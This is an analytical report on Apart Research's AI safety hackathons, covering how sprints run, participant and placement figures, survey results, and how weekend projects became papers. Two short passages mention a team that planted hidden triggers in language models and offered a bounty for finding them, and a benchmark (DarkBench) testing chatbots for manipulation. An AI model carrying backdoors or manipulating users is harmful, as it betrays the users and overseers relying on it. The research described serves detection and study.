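# Esben Kran and Apart Research: what weekend AI safety hackathons achieved and what was learned

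## Who Esben Kran is and how an Apart research sprint works

Apart Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It is known mainly for its research sprints, weekend hackathons in which small teams run a study and hand in a written report. Anyone can join, and many participants have never done AI safety research. Esben Kran co-founded Apart in 2022 and led it until 2025.

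### Kran and Apart

Before working on AI safety, Kran co-founded a small game studio, studied cognitive science and then worked on brain-computer interfaces, which included setting up a brain-imaging lab at Aarhus University, according to the biography he wrote for Apart Research. In 2022 he went to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work in the brain-computer industry. Instead he talked to AI safety researchers, who made him rethink how soon AI might match people's abilities in every area. He had also noticed that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was writing more than 15% of his code. He then founded Apart.

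In a 2023 grant application, Apart Research listed Kran as CEO and the machine learning researcher Fazl Barez as CTO. In another application in early 2024, it listed Kran as director and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director. Kran stepped back in 2025 but stayed on as an advisor and board member. As of October 2026, Apart Research's *About* page lists Jaime Raldúa Veuthey as CEO, Kran as a board member and Hoelscher-Obermaier as research advisor. Kran's later work is at Seldon Labs, which he co-founded with Finn Metz. Seldon Labs planned a San Francisco accelerator for five to ten AI security startups in early 2026.

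### Where Kran's reflections are

Kran does not seem to have written a full retrospective of the hackathons. His author page, *Esben Kran*, on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can) has announcements, results posts and a few essays. He also made a tag page on the research forum LessWrong, *Alignment Jam* (2023), using Apart's name for its early sprints, but the page only collects posts that came out of the events. In 2023 he told a donor that he "should write this into a post at some point", referring to his argument for pushing weekend projects towards academic publication.

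So his lessons have to be drawn from comments and forum answers. His best advice on format is in a comment on *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, a post by the student organiser Yixiong about an event at Georgia Tech. His longest account of what went wrong is a 2025 forum answer, written while Apart Research was asking the public for money, and the mistakes he lists are all about fundraising.

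Kran and his colleagues wrote most of this material to attract hackathon participants or persuade funders, and people with those aims lead with their best figures. The figures may well be right, but outsiders have checked few of them. Kran also posted results under his own name but wrote "we", so his opinions are hard to separate from Apart's before 2025. It gets easier after that, and by November 2025 an Apart Research fundraising post was calling him its "previous CEO".

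### One sprint, step by step

The AI testing hackathon of 16–18 December 2022 is a good example because its invitation and results are public and it was small enough to examine in full.

Apart starts by choosing a topic. For the AI Testing Hackathon, it was testing AI systems for safety, including benchmarks, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and mathematical verification of neural networks. In the announcement, *Join the AI Testing Hackathon* (2022), Kran argued that the EU's AI Act and new US standards would require this kind of testing, and that AI safety researchers had written relatively little about it. For many later sprints, Apart worked with a partner that had its own question. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on how AI systems interact, co-hosted a sprint to contribute to a report on multi-agent risks. METR, which measures what AI models can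 do, used Apart to get hundreds of test tasks made and to look for people to hire.

Apart prepared starter code and a reading list, and pointed people to project ideas on another of its websites, so that someone with no background could begin on Friday night. Kran also invited people who didn't code. He wrote that the pressure to perform at a top level seemed to drive some people out of AI safety, and he asked participants to treat the weekend as exploration.

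The event opened at 6 pm Central European Time on Friday. Haydn Belfield introduced AI governance and explained why testing mattered, and Kran gave a short talk on how to build a safety benchmark. Work began an hour later. Teams had one to six members. Some worked together at a local site, and others worked online through the chat service Discord and a virtual meeting space. Apart runs matching sessions for people who arrive without a team. Volunteer mentors answered questions on Discord over the weekend.

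Teams then had until 6 pm on Sunday, just under 48 hours, though hardly anyone works the whole time. Kran said participants at earlier hackathons had worked 16 hours on average. A couple of people had spent only a few hours, and one participant won a prize while attending a retreat the same weekend.

On Sunday each team submitted a PDF report and gave a five-minute presentation. Everyone who had submitted could vote on the other projects for three days, and then the judges met to pick the top four. Apart announced the winners on a live stream the following Thursday.

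In the results post, Apart Research counted 63 sign-ups, 34 people who submitted something and 11 final entries. It left one entry out because of "info hazards", meaning that publishing it might help someone do harm. The prizes totalled $2,200. Belfield and Kran were the only judges. When a reader said separate verdicts would have been more useful, one of them replied that they had ranked the projects independently and agreed on the top four and the honourable mention. That is somewhat reassuring, but Kran also organised the event and spoke at it, so his praise for the winners is not an outside opinion.

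The winning projects give a fair idea of what fits into a weekend:

- Agatha Duzan, Matthieu David and Jonathan Claybrough took an existing method that searches a language model's internal activity for a signal of whether a statement is true, without using any labelled answers. They tried it on moral scenarios, some clear-cut and some ambiguous. The clear cases fell into two separate groups and the ambiguous ones smeared out between them, which is what one would hope to see if the method picks up on ambiguity.
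- Alex Foote, working alone, built tools to follow how a model's error on different groups of words changes during training. At one point the error spiked for most words, and for a small set it did the reverse.
- A team of four looked for tasks on which larger versions of GPT-3 do worse than smaller ones. They tried counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations.
- Clément Dumas, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Liam Imadache planted hidden triggers in language models and offered 50 euros to the first person who could come up with a way to find one.

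The judges were generous to the GPT-3 team, congratulating it on two good cases of larger models doing worse. The summary at the top of the same post lists only one such case, along with one in which performance fell as models got larger and then recovered.

A reader was tougher on the honourable mention, a benchmark for how well a model resists bad training data. The team trained models on wrong answers and measured how quickly their performance dropped. The reader pointed out that this rewards slow learning of any kind, so a model that always answered "42" would get a perfect score. That is a serious flaw in the design, and the judges' published comment did not mention it. (They worried that each new task would need its own benchmark.)

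In the last step, Apart invites some teams to continue their work. Under the system it set up later, it emails the selected teams, who then have about two weeks to turn their submission into a polished blog post or something similar. According to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, this also serves as their application to the Studio, the first stage in turning a weekend project into a paper.

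The format has changed little since 2022. Teams in Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), announced for 6–8 November, would still have a weekend to produce a PDF report. Prizes had grown to $4,000, the submission form included a question about whether the team wanted to publish, and Apart promised winners a fast track into the Apart Fellowship.

### What Apart supplies and what a local site supplies

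The December 2022 sprint ran online and at five sites: Paris, Mexico City, Aarhus, Oxford and one in the Netherlands. Three months later, in *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* (2023), Kran advertised 12 locations for a single weekend. Apart could add sites that quickly because local hosts have to do only part of the work.

Apart chooses the topic, finds the speakers and judges, writes the starter materials, runs the submission platform and pays the main prizes. By late 2025 it was also giving each team $400 of free computing from its partners. The local host finds a room, brings in participants, usually feeds them, and keeps them motivated until Sunday.

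Renan Araujo ran a site in April 2023 for Condor Camp, a programme for Brazilian university students. In a comment on Apart's 2023 grant application, he wrote that Condor Camp had considered holding its own hackathon, but that coming up with good questions and finding speakers and mentors would have been too much work. With Apart doing that, Condor Camp hosted about 30 people. Erin Robertson, who hosted three sprints in London, wrote on the same page that they let her run technical events without putting much effort into mentoring. Both were supporting Apart's request for money, and Araujo was giving some himself, though he also wrote that he was less sure about the quality of the output.

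Sites vary a lot in what they offer. For a 2025 sprint on AI safety and physics, Trajectory Labs' page, *Apart Research Hackathon*, listed a coworking space in Toronto with coffee and tea but no meals, and directed everyone to register with Apart. The host of a 2026 hub in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, planned to stream Apart's talks and mentoring sessions into a shared workspace, according to the event page, *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon*.

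Bogotá, one of 17 hubs in that same sprint in June 2026, was at the other end. Its organiser, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, described it in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* (2026). The hub rented a large house, served seven meals, and found six speakers of its own, who stayed on as mentors. It cost about $3,430, or $104 for each of the 33 people who came on Friday, and Apart paid about $3,030 of that. These figures exclude the organiser's unpaid time and the sprint's platform, judging and prizes, which Apart was already paying for. The hub received 179 applications, but the organiser thought their own time was the real limit, because all the outreach and follow-up had to fit into nights and weekends around a full-time job.

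### How many people and projects

Apart has published running totals for its sprints since 2023. In the table, the last column is simple division.

| Date | Sprints | Participants | Projects | Participants per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 900+ | 168 | 5.4 |
| Early 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 6.0 |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | 485 | 7.2 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 10.3 |
| October 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 5.1 |

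The growth is real, but the participant column probably combines people who signed up with people who did the work. In December 2022 there were about three submitters and nearly six sign-ups per project, and the running totals are much closer to the sign-up ratio. Apart also capped teams at five or six people in those early events, so an average of six per project is hard to reach unless the count includes many people who never submitted anything. Bogotá had the same gap on a small scale, with 33 people on Friday and 25 who put their names to a report.

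The November 2025 row is odd because Apart raised its participant total by about 1,500 but left the number of reports at exactly 485, although it had run several more hackathons since the summer. The latest event explains part of this. In the same post, Apart credited that event with more than 1,000 participants while it was still going on, so those people can only have been sign-ups or arrivals, and their reports were not in yet. But the other new hackathons had finished and their reports should have raised the total, so most likely nobody updated the report count.

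This also makes the increase to 1,700 projects a year later look steeper than it was. Some of the increase must come from reports missing from the November count. Much of the rest is plausible because the events had become far bigger. The June 2026 sprint alone brought in 216 submissions, more than Apart had collected in total by early 2024. The project column is safer to rely on because each project leaves a report that people can read.

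Apart dates its first sprint to November 2022, but Kran had advertised a hackathon on language models that September and posted its results on 10 October. By his count, it drew 15 participants from 29 sign-ups. Apart's early 2024 total of 19 sprints leaves out this earlier hackathon, since it consists of the 17 sprints reported for 2023 and the November and December events of 2022. Perhaps Apart counts only from the first event under the Alignment Jam name. Adding the 15 participants would barely change the totals.

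## What the sprints did for the people who took part

In his 2025 forum answer about Apart Research, Kran wrote that the hackathons get people straight into research topics "without CV discrimination", and that anyone gets a chance to join the field on the quality of their work. Someone with no record in AI safety can spend a weekend on a real research question, find out whether they like it, and go home with a report to show people. Kran told a donor in 2023 that participants consistently used their projects to apply to other programmes.

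One former participant gave Apart about $300 because the hackathons seemed an important way into the field, and later asked on a forum, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Kran's answer is right only if the sprints led some people to work on AI safety who otherwise wouldn't have, which is much harder to show than that participants valued them.

### What participants told Apart

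After its sprints, Apart asked participants how likely they were to recommend the event and whether it had changed their chances of working in the field. The figures for single sprints come from Kran's *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022), *Results from the interpretability hackathon* and Apart Research's December 2022 results post. The later figures come from grant applications and seem to combine several events.

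| Reported | People or sprints | Survey answers | Would recommend (out of 10) | Rise in chance of working in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 15 participants | not given | not given | 12.5% |
| November 2022 | about 70 submitters | 28 | 9 | 7.5 points |
| December 2022 | 34 submitters | not given | 8 | 10 points |
| 2023 | 13 sprints | not given | 8.7 | 9.15% |
| Early 2024 | 19 sprints | not given | 8.6 | 9.15 points |
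| Late 2024 | 20+ sprints | not given | 8.9 | not given |

Apart Research's 2023 application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, mislabels the 8.7 as a "net promoter score". A net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. It can range from -100 to 100, and it can't be calculated from an average. For example, an average of 8.7 gives a score of 70 if 70% of people answer 9 and the rest answer 8, but a score of 35 if 35% answer 10 and the rest answer 8.

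In early 2024, Apart Research also called an 8.6 a net promoter score, though it explained that the number measured how likely people were to recommend the event. By late 2024, it had calculated a real net promoter score of 64, which is good, with an average answer of 8.9. The earlier mistake can't have made Apart look better, since 8.7 would be a very poor score on a scale that goes up to 100.

The rise of 9.15 percentage points matters more because it is about careers. Apart gave the same number in 2023 and in early 2024, although it had run six more sprints in between, so it was probably reusing an old result. It also didn't say how many people had answered. The table gives a sample size only for the November 2022 sprint, where 147 people signed up, about 70 submitted a project and 28 filled in the survey. People who dropped out during the weekend were unlikely to fill it in.

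In the November survey, the average respondent put their chance of working on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at 52.5% before the weekend and 60% afterwards. The starting figure is high for one small branch of AI safety, probably both because the sprint attracted people who were already on their way into the field and because participants are not very good at predicting their own futures.

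By November 2025, Apart had collected 485 reports. At about three people per report, as in the early sprints, around 1,450 people had finished a project. If each of them really became 9.15 percentage points more likely to have an AI safety career, the field should eventually gain about 130 people. Apart had counted 30 placements. Some of the other hundred may still be studying or may have jobs Apart never heard about, but people who have just had a good weekend probably also overestimate how much it will change them.

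Apart also reported in early 2024 that 80% of participants thought the weekend was worth at least twice as much as what they would otherwise have done. Their answers depend on the alternative, so someone who would have watched television could say the weekend was worth ten times as much. A funder would want to know whether the same person would have taken an online course or joined another programme a few months later. To find out, Apart would need to compare participants with similar people who didn't take part. It published no such comparison, and it didn't report following up with participants a year later.

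In its late 2024 application, Apart wrote that participants had rated the event's impact on their decision to pursue an AI safety career at 5.7 out of 10. This is the most useful survey result and the least flattering. Participants liked the weekend much more than it changed their plans, which is about what one would expect from a two-day event.

### Thirty placements

Apart had counted 26 placements at more than 20 organisations by mid-2025, and 30 by that November. Those 30 equal 0.6% of the 5,000 participants it claimed at the time, but that total probably includes people who only signed up. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 1,450 people who finished something, which gives about 2%.

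If all 30 people with placements had gone through the Apart Fellowship, the months-long programme for selected teams, the placement rate among fellows would be about 29%, since Apart had had 105 fellows by then. Apart doesn't say that they were all fellows. The Foresight Institute's 2026 biography of Apart's current CEO, *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, credits Apart with having "placed fellows" at METR, Oxford and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. But in late 2024 Apart was also advertising the careers of people it described only as hackathon participants. If any of them are among the 30, the rate for fellows is lower than 29%. Even a 29% rate would be weak evidence about the effect of the weekends, because Apart had already picked the fellows for doing well and then given them months of support.

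"Placement" is also a broad term. Kran's 2025 list of jobs includes positions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and AI for Animals, at least four at the AI company Martian, and one as co-founder of a startup. He listed places on training programmes separately. One of Apart's best-known former fellows worked at both FAR.AI and Martian, so 30 placements could represent fewer than 30 people.

Apart followed up more closely on its March 2024 sprint with METR, which had 168 participants, ten of whom became fellows. Six months later, Apart reported that six of the ten were moving from jobs in tech and cybersecurity into AI safety, and that the other four were still studying. Those six were 3.6% of the participants, and they may not yet have had jobs in AI safety.

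These small percentages don't mean that the sprints failed. Apart Research wrote in November 2025 that it had designed a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit, and if anyone can come for a weekend, most people won't go on to work in the field. Thirty good researchers would be a lot for a small nonprofit to have added, but how many it added depends on how many of them would have entered the field anyway.

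### Three people and how they got in

Sami Jawhar's case is the best evidence that the weekend itself helped participants. In mid-2025, Apart Research told funders about a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who had taken part in the METR sprint and then joined METR's technical staff "largely because of our event". It didn't name him, but he was almost certainly Jawhar, whom it described in nearly the same words that November. METR was looking for people to hire as well as for test tasks, and it could judge Jawhar on a sample of the work it needed, which is how Kran says the format should work.

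Still, Jawhar was already technically experienced, and METR might have found him some other way. He also worked on a project in Apart's lab shortly after the sprint and presented it at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The word "largely" is also Apart's, and Apart quoted neither Jawhar nor METR in those two documents.

Apart says Philip Quirke started with no AI experience. He had been a software architect, business analyst and Agile coach, and had managed teams of up to 30 people, according to his FAR.AI profile. In its early 2024 application, Apart quoted an unnamed fellow who had found the hackathon "a tough weekend", made a little progress and received encouraging feedback. The fellow added that any future job in AI safety would be thanks to Apart Lab, the fellowship programme's name at the time. Apart later published nearly the same sentence under Quirke's name, so the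 earlier quote is presumably his.

By that time FAR.AI had hired Quirke as a project manager. He later became a research lead at Martian, and Apart credits him with five papers and $90,000 in grants. His change of career began with the hackathon, but he credited the fellowship, and he did so before FAR.AI hired him. That job was to manage research projects, and he had been managing people for years. Apart probably gave him the AI knowledge and contacts to use skills he already had.

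Joseph Miller's account is the most careful of the three. Miller first learned about mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering how a model works) at Apart's hackathons, found a collaborator there and wrote a first research blog post. By late 2024 Miller was doing that research full time, and wrote that the hackathons had "substantially accelerated / partly caused" this. Miller doesn't mention Apart's fellowship in the quote, so the credit is for the hackathons themselves. Miller was also a scholar at MATS, a mentored training programme for AI safety researchers, which must have helped.

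Apart has more stories like these. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Apart Fellowship had saved them 1.5 to 2 years. Cameron Tice, who founded the safety organisation Geodesic Research, said their life changed when they applied for an Apart hackathon. Kran wrote in 2025 that he was surprised by how much anecdotes mattered to funders and that Apart had used them too little. These stories show that people can get from a weekend hackathon to a research job. But Apart chose them as its best cases, and nobody has collected the stories of people who tried a sprint and decided that AI safety wasn't for them.

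### Why nobody knows the real number

When the funder Yashvardhan Sharma backed Apart Research's 2023 application for hackathon funding, Sharma suggested following participants' careers and recording new jobs and promotions. Kran replied that people had found jobs at Oxford, ARC Evals (now METR) and Apart itself, but that Apart hadn't had the capacity to track everyone, so "it's not comprehensive data at all".

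In late 2024, Apart told funders that it would measure placement rates and long-term careers. A year later it wrote that it had collected only limited data on people at local sites and was working to improve this. Organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several career changes that it hadn't counted. So the figure of 30 is probably too low as a count of former participants with jobs in AI safety, though it could easily be too high as a count of those who have their jobs because of Apart.

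Other programmes have followed up with participants better. MATS surveyed and interviewed participants again about five months after a 2024 extension of its training. That extension had only 36 people, and tracking thousands of hackathon participants would be much more work, but Apart could have picked 100 former participants at random and kept emailing them until most had replied.

Local organisers can see what participants do after a hackathon because they keep meeting them. Georgia Tech's student AI safety group ran a track at a campus hackathon in 2024–25 with support from Apart and Anthropic. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, reports that about half of those who submitted a project went on to join the group's introductory course or become engaged members. This is better evidence than a survey at the end of the weekend because it records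 what people did next. But joining the course is an easy step, and Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than a fifth of the people on it become engaged members. They also don't say how many people submitted projects.

After hosting about 30 people for Condor Camp in April 2023, Renan Araujo wrote that the event had helped some of the programme's former members stay involved, and had "reactivated" one who wasn't working on AI governance. That person led a team, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a fellowship at CHERI, a Swiss programme for research on catastrophic risks. The weekend made a clear difference to this person, and their report was useful in the way Kran described. But Condor Camp had already introduced them to AI safety, so the sprint brought back someone who had drifted away.

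### Who comes, and who gets in

In his 2025 answer, Kran rejected the idea that Apart is "an undergraduate talent pipeline". He wrote that most participants were graduate students or further along, and that 30–40% were mid-career technical people, but said he could double-check the numbers. He thought most of Apart's impact came from the mid-career participants, a group that includes Jawhar and Quirke. Even by Kran's estimate, though, this group is a minority, and many of the other participants could still be undergraduates.

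The mix of participants depends heavily on who recruits them. AI Safety México ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara for Apart's June 2026 sprint, and 65 of the 106 people who registered attended. They were mostly students or people early in their careers, many of them from two partner universities, and none had done AI safety research before. Many expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards research on the first day. Kran's estimate for 2025 may still be right, since the Mexican organisers recruited through universities and aimed at beginners, but it can't describe every site.

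The Bogotá site in the same sprint was less open than Kran's description suggests. It had 179 applicants for about 40 places, and the organisers accepted around 60, expecting some to drop out. They asked each applicant what problem they would work on and how they would start. Gelves (2026) explains in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that they also considered credentials and favoured people who already knew something about AI safety. Applicants who missed out could presumably still take part online, but the room, meals and mentors were for the people the organisers had picked.

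The selection may have worked. Bogotá's teams submitted 11 projects, and six of them ranked in the top fifth of the 216 entries worldwide. The Mexican teams submitted 19, with one in the top fifth and four in the top half, where an average group would have had nine or ten. AI Safety México concluded that prior experience mattered less than it had expected, but those rankings don't clearly support that. Still, of the 13 Bogotá participants who answered a survey beforehand, only two had published any AI safety work, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the subject. Gelves thinks that people's answers about what they want to build predict the quality of their project better than their credentials do. That would support Kran's distrust of CVs, but Gelves gives no figures for it, and the mentors available all weekend in Bogotá may also have helped.

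Sixteen of the 33 people who came to the Bogotá house answered Apart's survey afterwards. All 16 were satisfied, their average likelihood of recommending the event was 9.3 out of 10, and ten thought the weekend was worth at least five times what they would otherwise have done. Fourteen said they were now trying to move into AI safety. Gelves suggests taking that last number "with a pinch of salt", which seems right, since the organisers had favoured applicants who were already interested. The survey probably also missed some of the people who had the worst time. One strong participant dropped out partly because the organisers hadn't published a list of who was coming, so there was no way to tell who would be good to work with.

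Nine of the 16 said they were continuing their project or starting related work. A month later, Gelves was trying to keep them going with one-to-one conversations, a picnic and a daily message about ways to get started in the field. Apart had not yet chosen which teams to take further.

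## How weekend projects became papers

Even a prize-winning weekend report needs much more work to become a paper. It usually has one or two small experiments and covers little earlier work, and its authors may have first met on the Friday. Apart therefore runs two programs for the months after a sprint. The Fellowship began in 2023, and since late 2024 teams have gone through the shorter Studio first.

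### The Studio and the Fellowship

In its early 2024 application, Apart Research described the Fellowship as three to six months of remote work in which fellows ran their own project and became first authors of the resulting paper. Apart provided mentors, project management, deadlines and internal peer review. An undergraduate fellow told Apart that the Fellowship had helped them turn "a rough hackathon submission" into a proper conference paper. Ten of the 24 fellows to date had finished their research. Apart told a funder who wondered whether the application was exaggerated that, for much of 2023, it had the equivalent of only two full-time staff for the sprints and the Fellowship together.

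Apart added the Studio so that a team could find out in six weeks, instead of six months, whether its idea is worth pursuing. After two weeks polishing their weekend report, teams that want to continue spend about four weeks writing a research proposal, according to Apart's guide for teams, *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*. Staff give feedback on Discord, and each participant fills in a short progress form every week.

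For the polished version, Apart Research asks teams to find the most similar earlier study and explain how theirs differs. It also suggests running more samples, estimating the uncertainty in the results and discussing limitations. But it warns teams not to try to improve their method at this point, because they will probably take on too much.

By 2026, Apart was usually inviting the top 5–20% of sprint projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants went on to the Fellowship, according to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. Roughly 2–8% of projects therefore reach the Fellowship, which now takes 12 to 24 weeks at ten or more hours a week, normally without a stipend. The 20% figure looks optimistic for the biggest sprints. One sprint in September 2026 had 234 entries, so 20% would be 47 teams, and Apart had supported only 45 people in the Studio in its first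 year.

Apart Research narrows the field this much on purpose. In November 2025, it wrote that it would rather concentrate its help on the most promising people and projects than push everyone through. It called dropping people after a sprint or the Studio "a feature", because they still leave with some research experience and a report. Apart selects people based on their work at every stage, so the weekend report serves as their application.

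People with full-time jobs can produce a report without quitting, but a single weekend is a small sample of their work. The result depends partly on who else was on the team and whether the idea happened to work by Sunday. Apart gets a second look at the teams it invites to the Studio, but not at those it passed over. It sometimes places a reliable person on another team after turning down their own proposal.

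Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships, in which experts from another organisation set the research question and mentor the team for about 16 weeks. Some of these recruit through a sprint, but others take ordinary applications. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* (2026), for example, advertised mentor-led projects on checking that AI-written code does what people want.

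### Alex Foote's neurons

Alex Foote's entry in the November 2022 interpretability hackathon is a good project to follow because both the weekend version and the later papers are public.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron is a small unit inside the model that produces a number, called its activation, for each token. To guess what a neuron responds to, researchers often read the texts that activate it most. These texts can be long, and most of their words may be irrelevant.

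Over the weekend, Foote wrote a program that removed words from such a text until it had the shortest piece that still activated the neuron. It then used another language model, BERT, to swap the remaining words for likely alternatives and recorded which swaps switched the neuron off. One neuron, for example, responded to formatting code for a figure, and its activation fell from 2.90 to 0.04 once the program had removed the punctuation at the start. Foote included two case studies of neurons whose behaviour hadn't been obvious from the full texts.

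Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the event with Kran, called the project "really awesome" and offered to discuss turning it into a more robust tool. Commenting in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, Nanda also pointed out a mistake. The model processes text from left to right, so a neuron's activation on one token can't depend on later tokens, and removing or swapping them reveals nothing about that activation. Foote's own example seems to show the problem. Five strings with different endings all scored exactly 2.90, probably because the neuron had fired before the endings began.

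By April 2023, Nanda and Kran were co-authors of a workshop paper with Foote, along with Fazl Barez and Ioannis Konstas. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, fixed the mistake by discarding the text after the token with the highest activation. Their program starts from that token alone and adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value. It then masks each token in turn to see how much it matters:

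importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ original activation)

If masking a word cuts the activation from 2.0 to 0.4, the word's importance is 0.8. The program keeps words above 0.75 and treats the others as blanks that any word can fill. It uses BERT to find alternatives, as Foote had done over the weekend.

The main addition was a way to check the answers. The program combines its examples into a graph of the tokens that make the neuron fire and the tokens that must come before them. Researchers can use this graph to predict where the neuron will fire in new text, then compare the predictions with where it actually fires. Foote and colleagues took 50 random neurons from each layer of a six-layer model, built each neuron's graph from ten texts and tested it on ten others. In the first layer, the graphs found on average 85% of the tokens on which the neuron fired (recall), and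 74% of their predicted firings were right (precision). In the last layer, these fell to 67% and 45%.

A longer version, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), followed in May. It applied the method to all 18,432 neurons, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics card, and compared it with two simple alternatives. One predicts that a neuron will fire on any token that has activated it before, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match. F1 in the table combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

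| Method | First layer: precision | First layer: recall | First layer: F1 | Last layer: precision | Last layer: recall | Last layer: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron graphs | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs have the best combined score in every layer, but by the last layer most of their predicted firings are wrong. The model was also easy to work with because its design encourages each neuron to respond to one thing. The tests used only the texts that activated each neuron most.

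Foote and colleagues searched the graphs of every neuron in the model and found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same graph. One of these pairs, from the second and fifth layers, had identical graphs. Foote and colleagues concluded that these two neurons behave identically, but the evidence is too weak to show this. Graphs in the fifth layer have an average F1 of only 0.38, so two neurons could share a graph and still respond differently to other text.

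The basic idea came from the weekend. Over the next six months, with help from an unusually well-qualified judge, Foote added the correction, a way to measure success, a comparison with simpler methods and a run on a whole model. Those additions are most of what makes the research usable by other people.

Apart later described the work as an ICLR 2023 publication, but ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists it under the conference's workshops. These are usually less selective than the main conference. The index also lists a workshop paper that Foote published alone in 2024, so the project seems to have been the start of further research.

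At the same hackathon as Foote, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier (later Apart's co-director), Oscar Persson and Jochem Hölscher tested a method for editing single facts in a language model. After they edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The standard test for such side effects missed this, so they proposed a harder one. Apart later listed the robustness of model editing as a subject of its publications, so this project presumably became a paper too.

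### A result that went to a forum

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo took a faster route with *We Discovered An Neuron*, their weekend entry in the next interpretability sprint. They wanted to know how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses between "a" and "an" when it produces one token at a time and the right choice depends on the next word. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time and watched how the model's prediction changed. They found that a single neuron in the large version of GPT-2 was largely responsible for predicting "an".

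They published the result on LessWrong on 11 February 2023 as *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. They also reported that the neuron's weights matched the model's internal representation of "an", which led them to other neurons that each predict one particular token. They still couldn't fully explain how the model predicts which word is coming. The post counts as a success even without a conference paper. It has 143 points, the highest score on Kran's list of forum posts from the sprints.

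### What partners got

In 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation wanted examples of how systems of several AIs can fail, for a report on multi-agent risks. Its sprint with Apart drew over 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions. According to Apart Research, the submissions led to two workshop papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and two contributions to the report. Teams had a good reason to work on what the Foundation needed, since Lausanne AI Alignment's *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* advertised the chance to co-author the report with more than 35 others from places such as Oxford and DeepMind.

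Lewis Hammond, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director, told Apart that the organising had gone smoothly and that many more people had taken part than expected. His comments don't show how good the submissions were, but the Foundation organised another hackathon with Apart the next year, which is probably a better sign. Some of the teams in the Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a NeurIPS 2024 competition to build AI agents that cooperate, had met at that hackathon.

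METR's sprint of 22–24 March 2024 was meant to produce test tasks for AI systems, not papers. *Join the AI evaluation tasks bounty hackathon* (2024) promised three times what a professional would earn for doing the task, so a task that takes a software engineer ten hours could pay $4,500. The local organiser Safe AI Lausanne told participants that each task needed automatic scoring from 0 to 1 and had to be free of bugs and loopholes. Participants also had to test their tasks on each other and agree to keep them out of AI training data, since a model that has seen the answers can pass without being able to do the work.

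The only figure for what METR received is the "hundreds of Tasks" that Apart Research mentioned in 2025. With 168 participants, that would be more than one task each, written and tested in a weekend, so the total probably includes ideas and unfinished drafts. Apart doesn't say how many tasks METR paid for or used, which would be a much better measure of the work's quality.

### How many reports became papers

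By November 2025, Apart counted 22 peer-reviewed publications and 485 sprint reports, or one publication for every 22 reports. If each paper grew out of a different report, 4.5% of reports became papers. The true share is lower if some papers didn't start in a sprint, if one report led to several papers, or if Apart hadn't updated the number of reports, as seems likely. On the other hand, reports from the latest sprints had no time to become papers, and Apart may not know about teams that published without its help.

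A 4.5% rate is about what to expect from a programme that takes 2–8% of projects all the way through. It is low for a research group but reasonable for an open event where many people are trying research for the first time.

DarkBench, Apart's best-known paper, is weak evidence for what hackathons produce, because it may not have started at one. It tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour, and ICLR 2025 selected it for an oral presentation, which only a small share of papers get. Apart calls it a key result but doesn't say that it began at a hackathon. Apart also doesn't say this about the other paper among its highlights, *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, a critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests that helped to establish the expertise of what Apart calls its core team. Foote's paper and the two from the Cooperative AI Foundation event did come from weekend projects, and all three were workshop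 papers.

In early 2026, Apart Research was still advertising 22 peer-reviewed papers, but by October it was advertising "60+" publications in AI safety. Apart could hardly have got almost 40 more papers through peer review in nine months, after 22 in about three years. It doesn't describe the 60+ publications as peer-reviewed, so they probably include preprints (papers that researchers post online themselves) and perhaps work by Apart's own research staff. Apart had counted loosely before. In early 2024 it said its fellows had published six papers in 2023, of which only three had been accepted at a conference or workshop. Even if all 60 publications had come from sprints, they would be 3.5% of the 1,700 projects Apart had by October 2026.

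### Should weekend projects become papers?

In 2023, Renan Araujo, the Condor Camp organiser, wrote on the page of Apart Research's application that focusing on publication might be a mistake if the work wasn't very good, and wanted someone more technical to assess it. Araujo also saw benefits, since reviewers would give teams outside feedback and the prospect of publication would motivate them.

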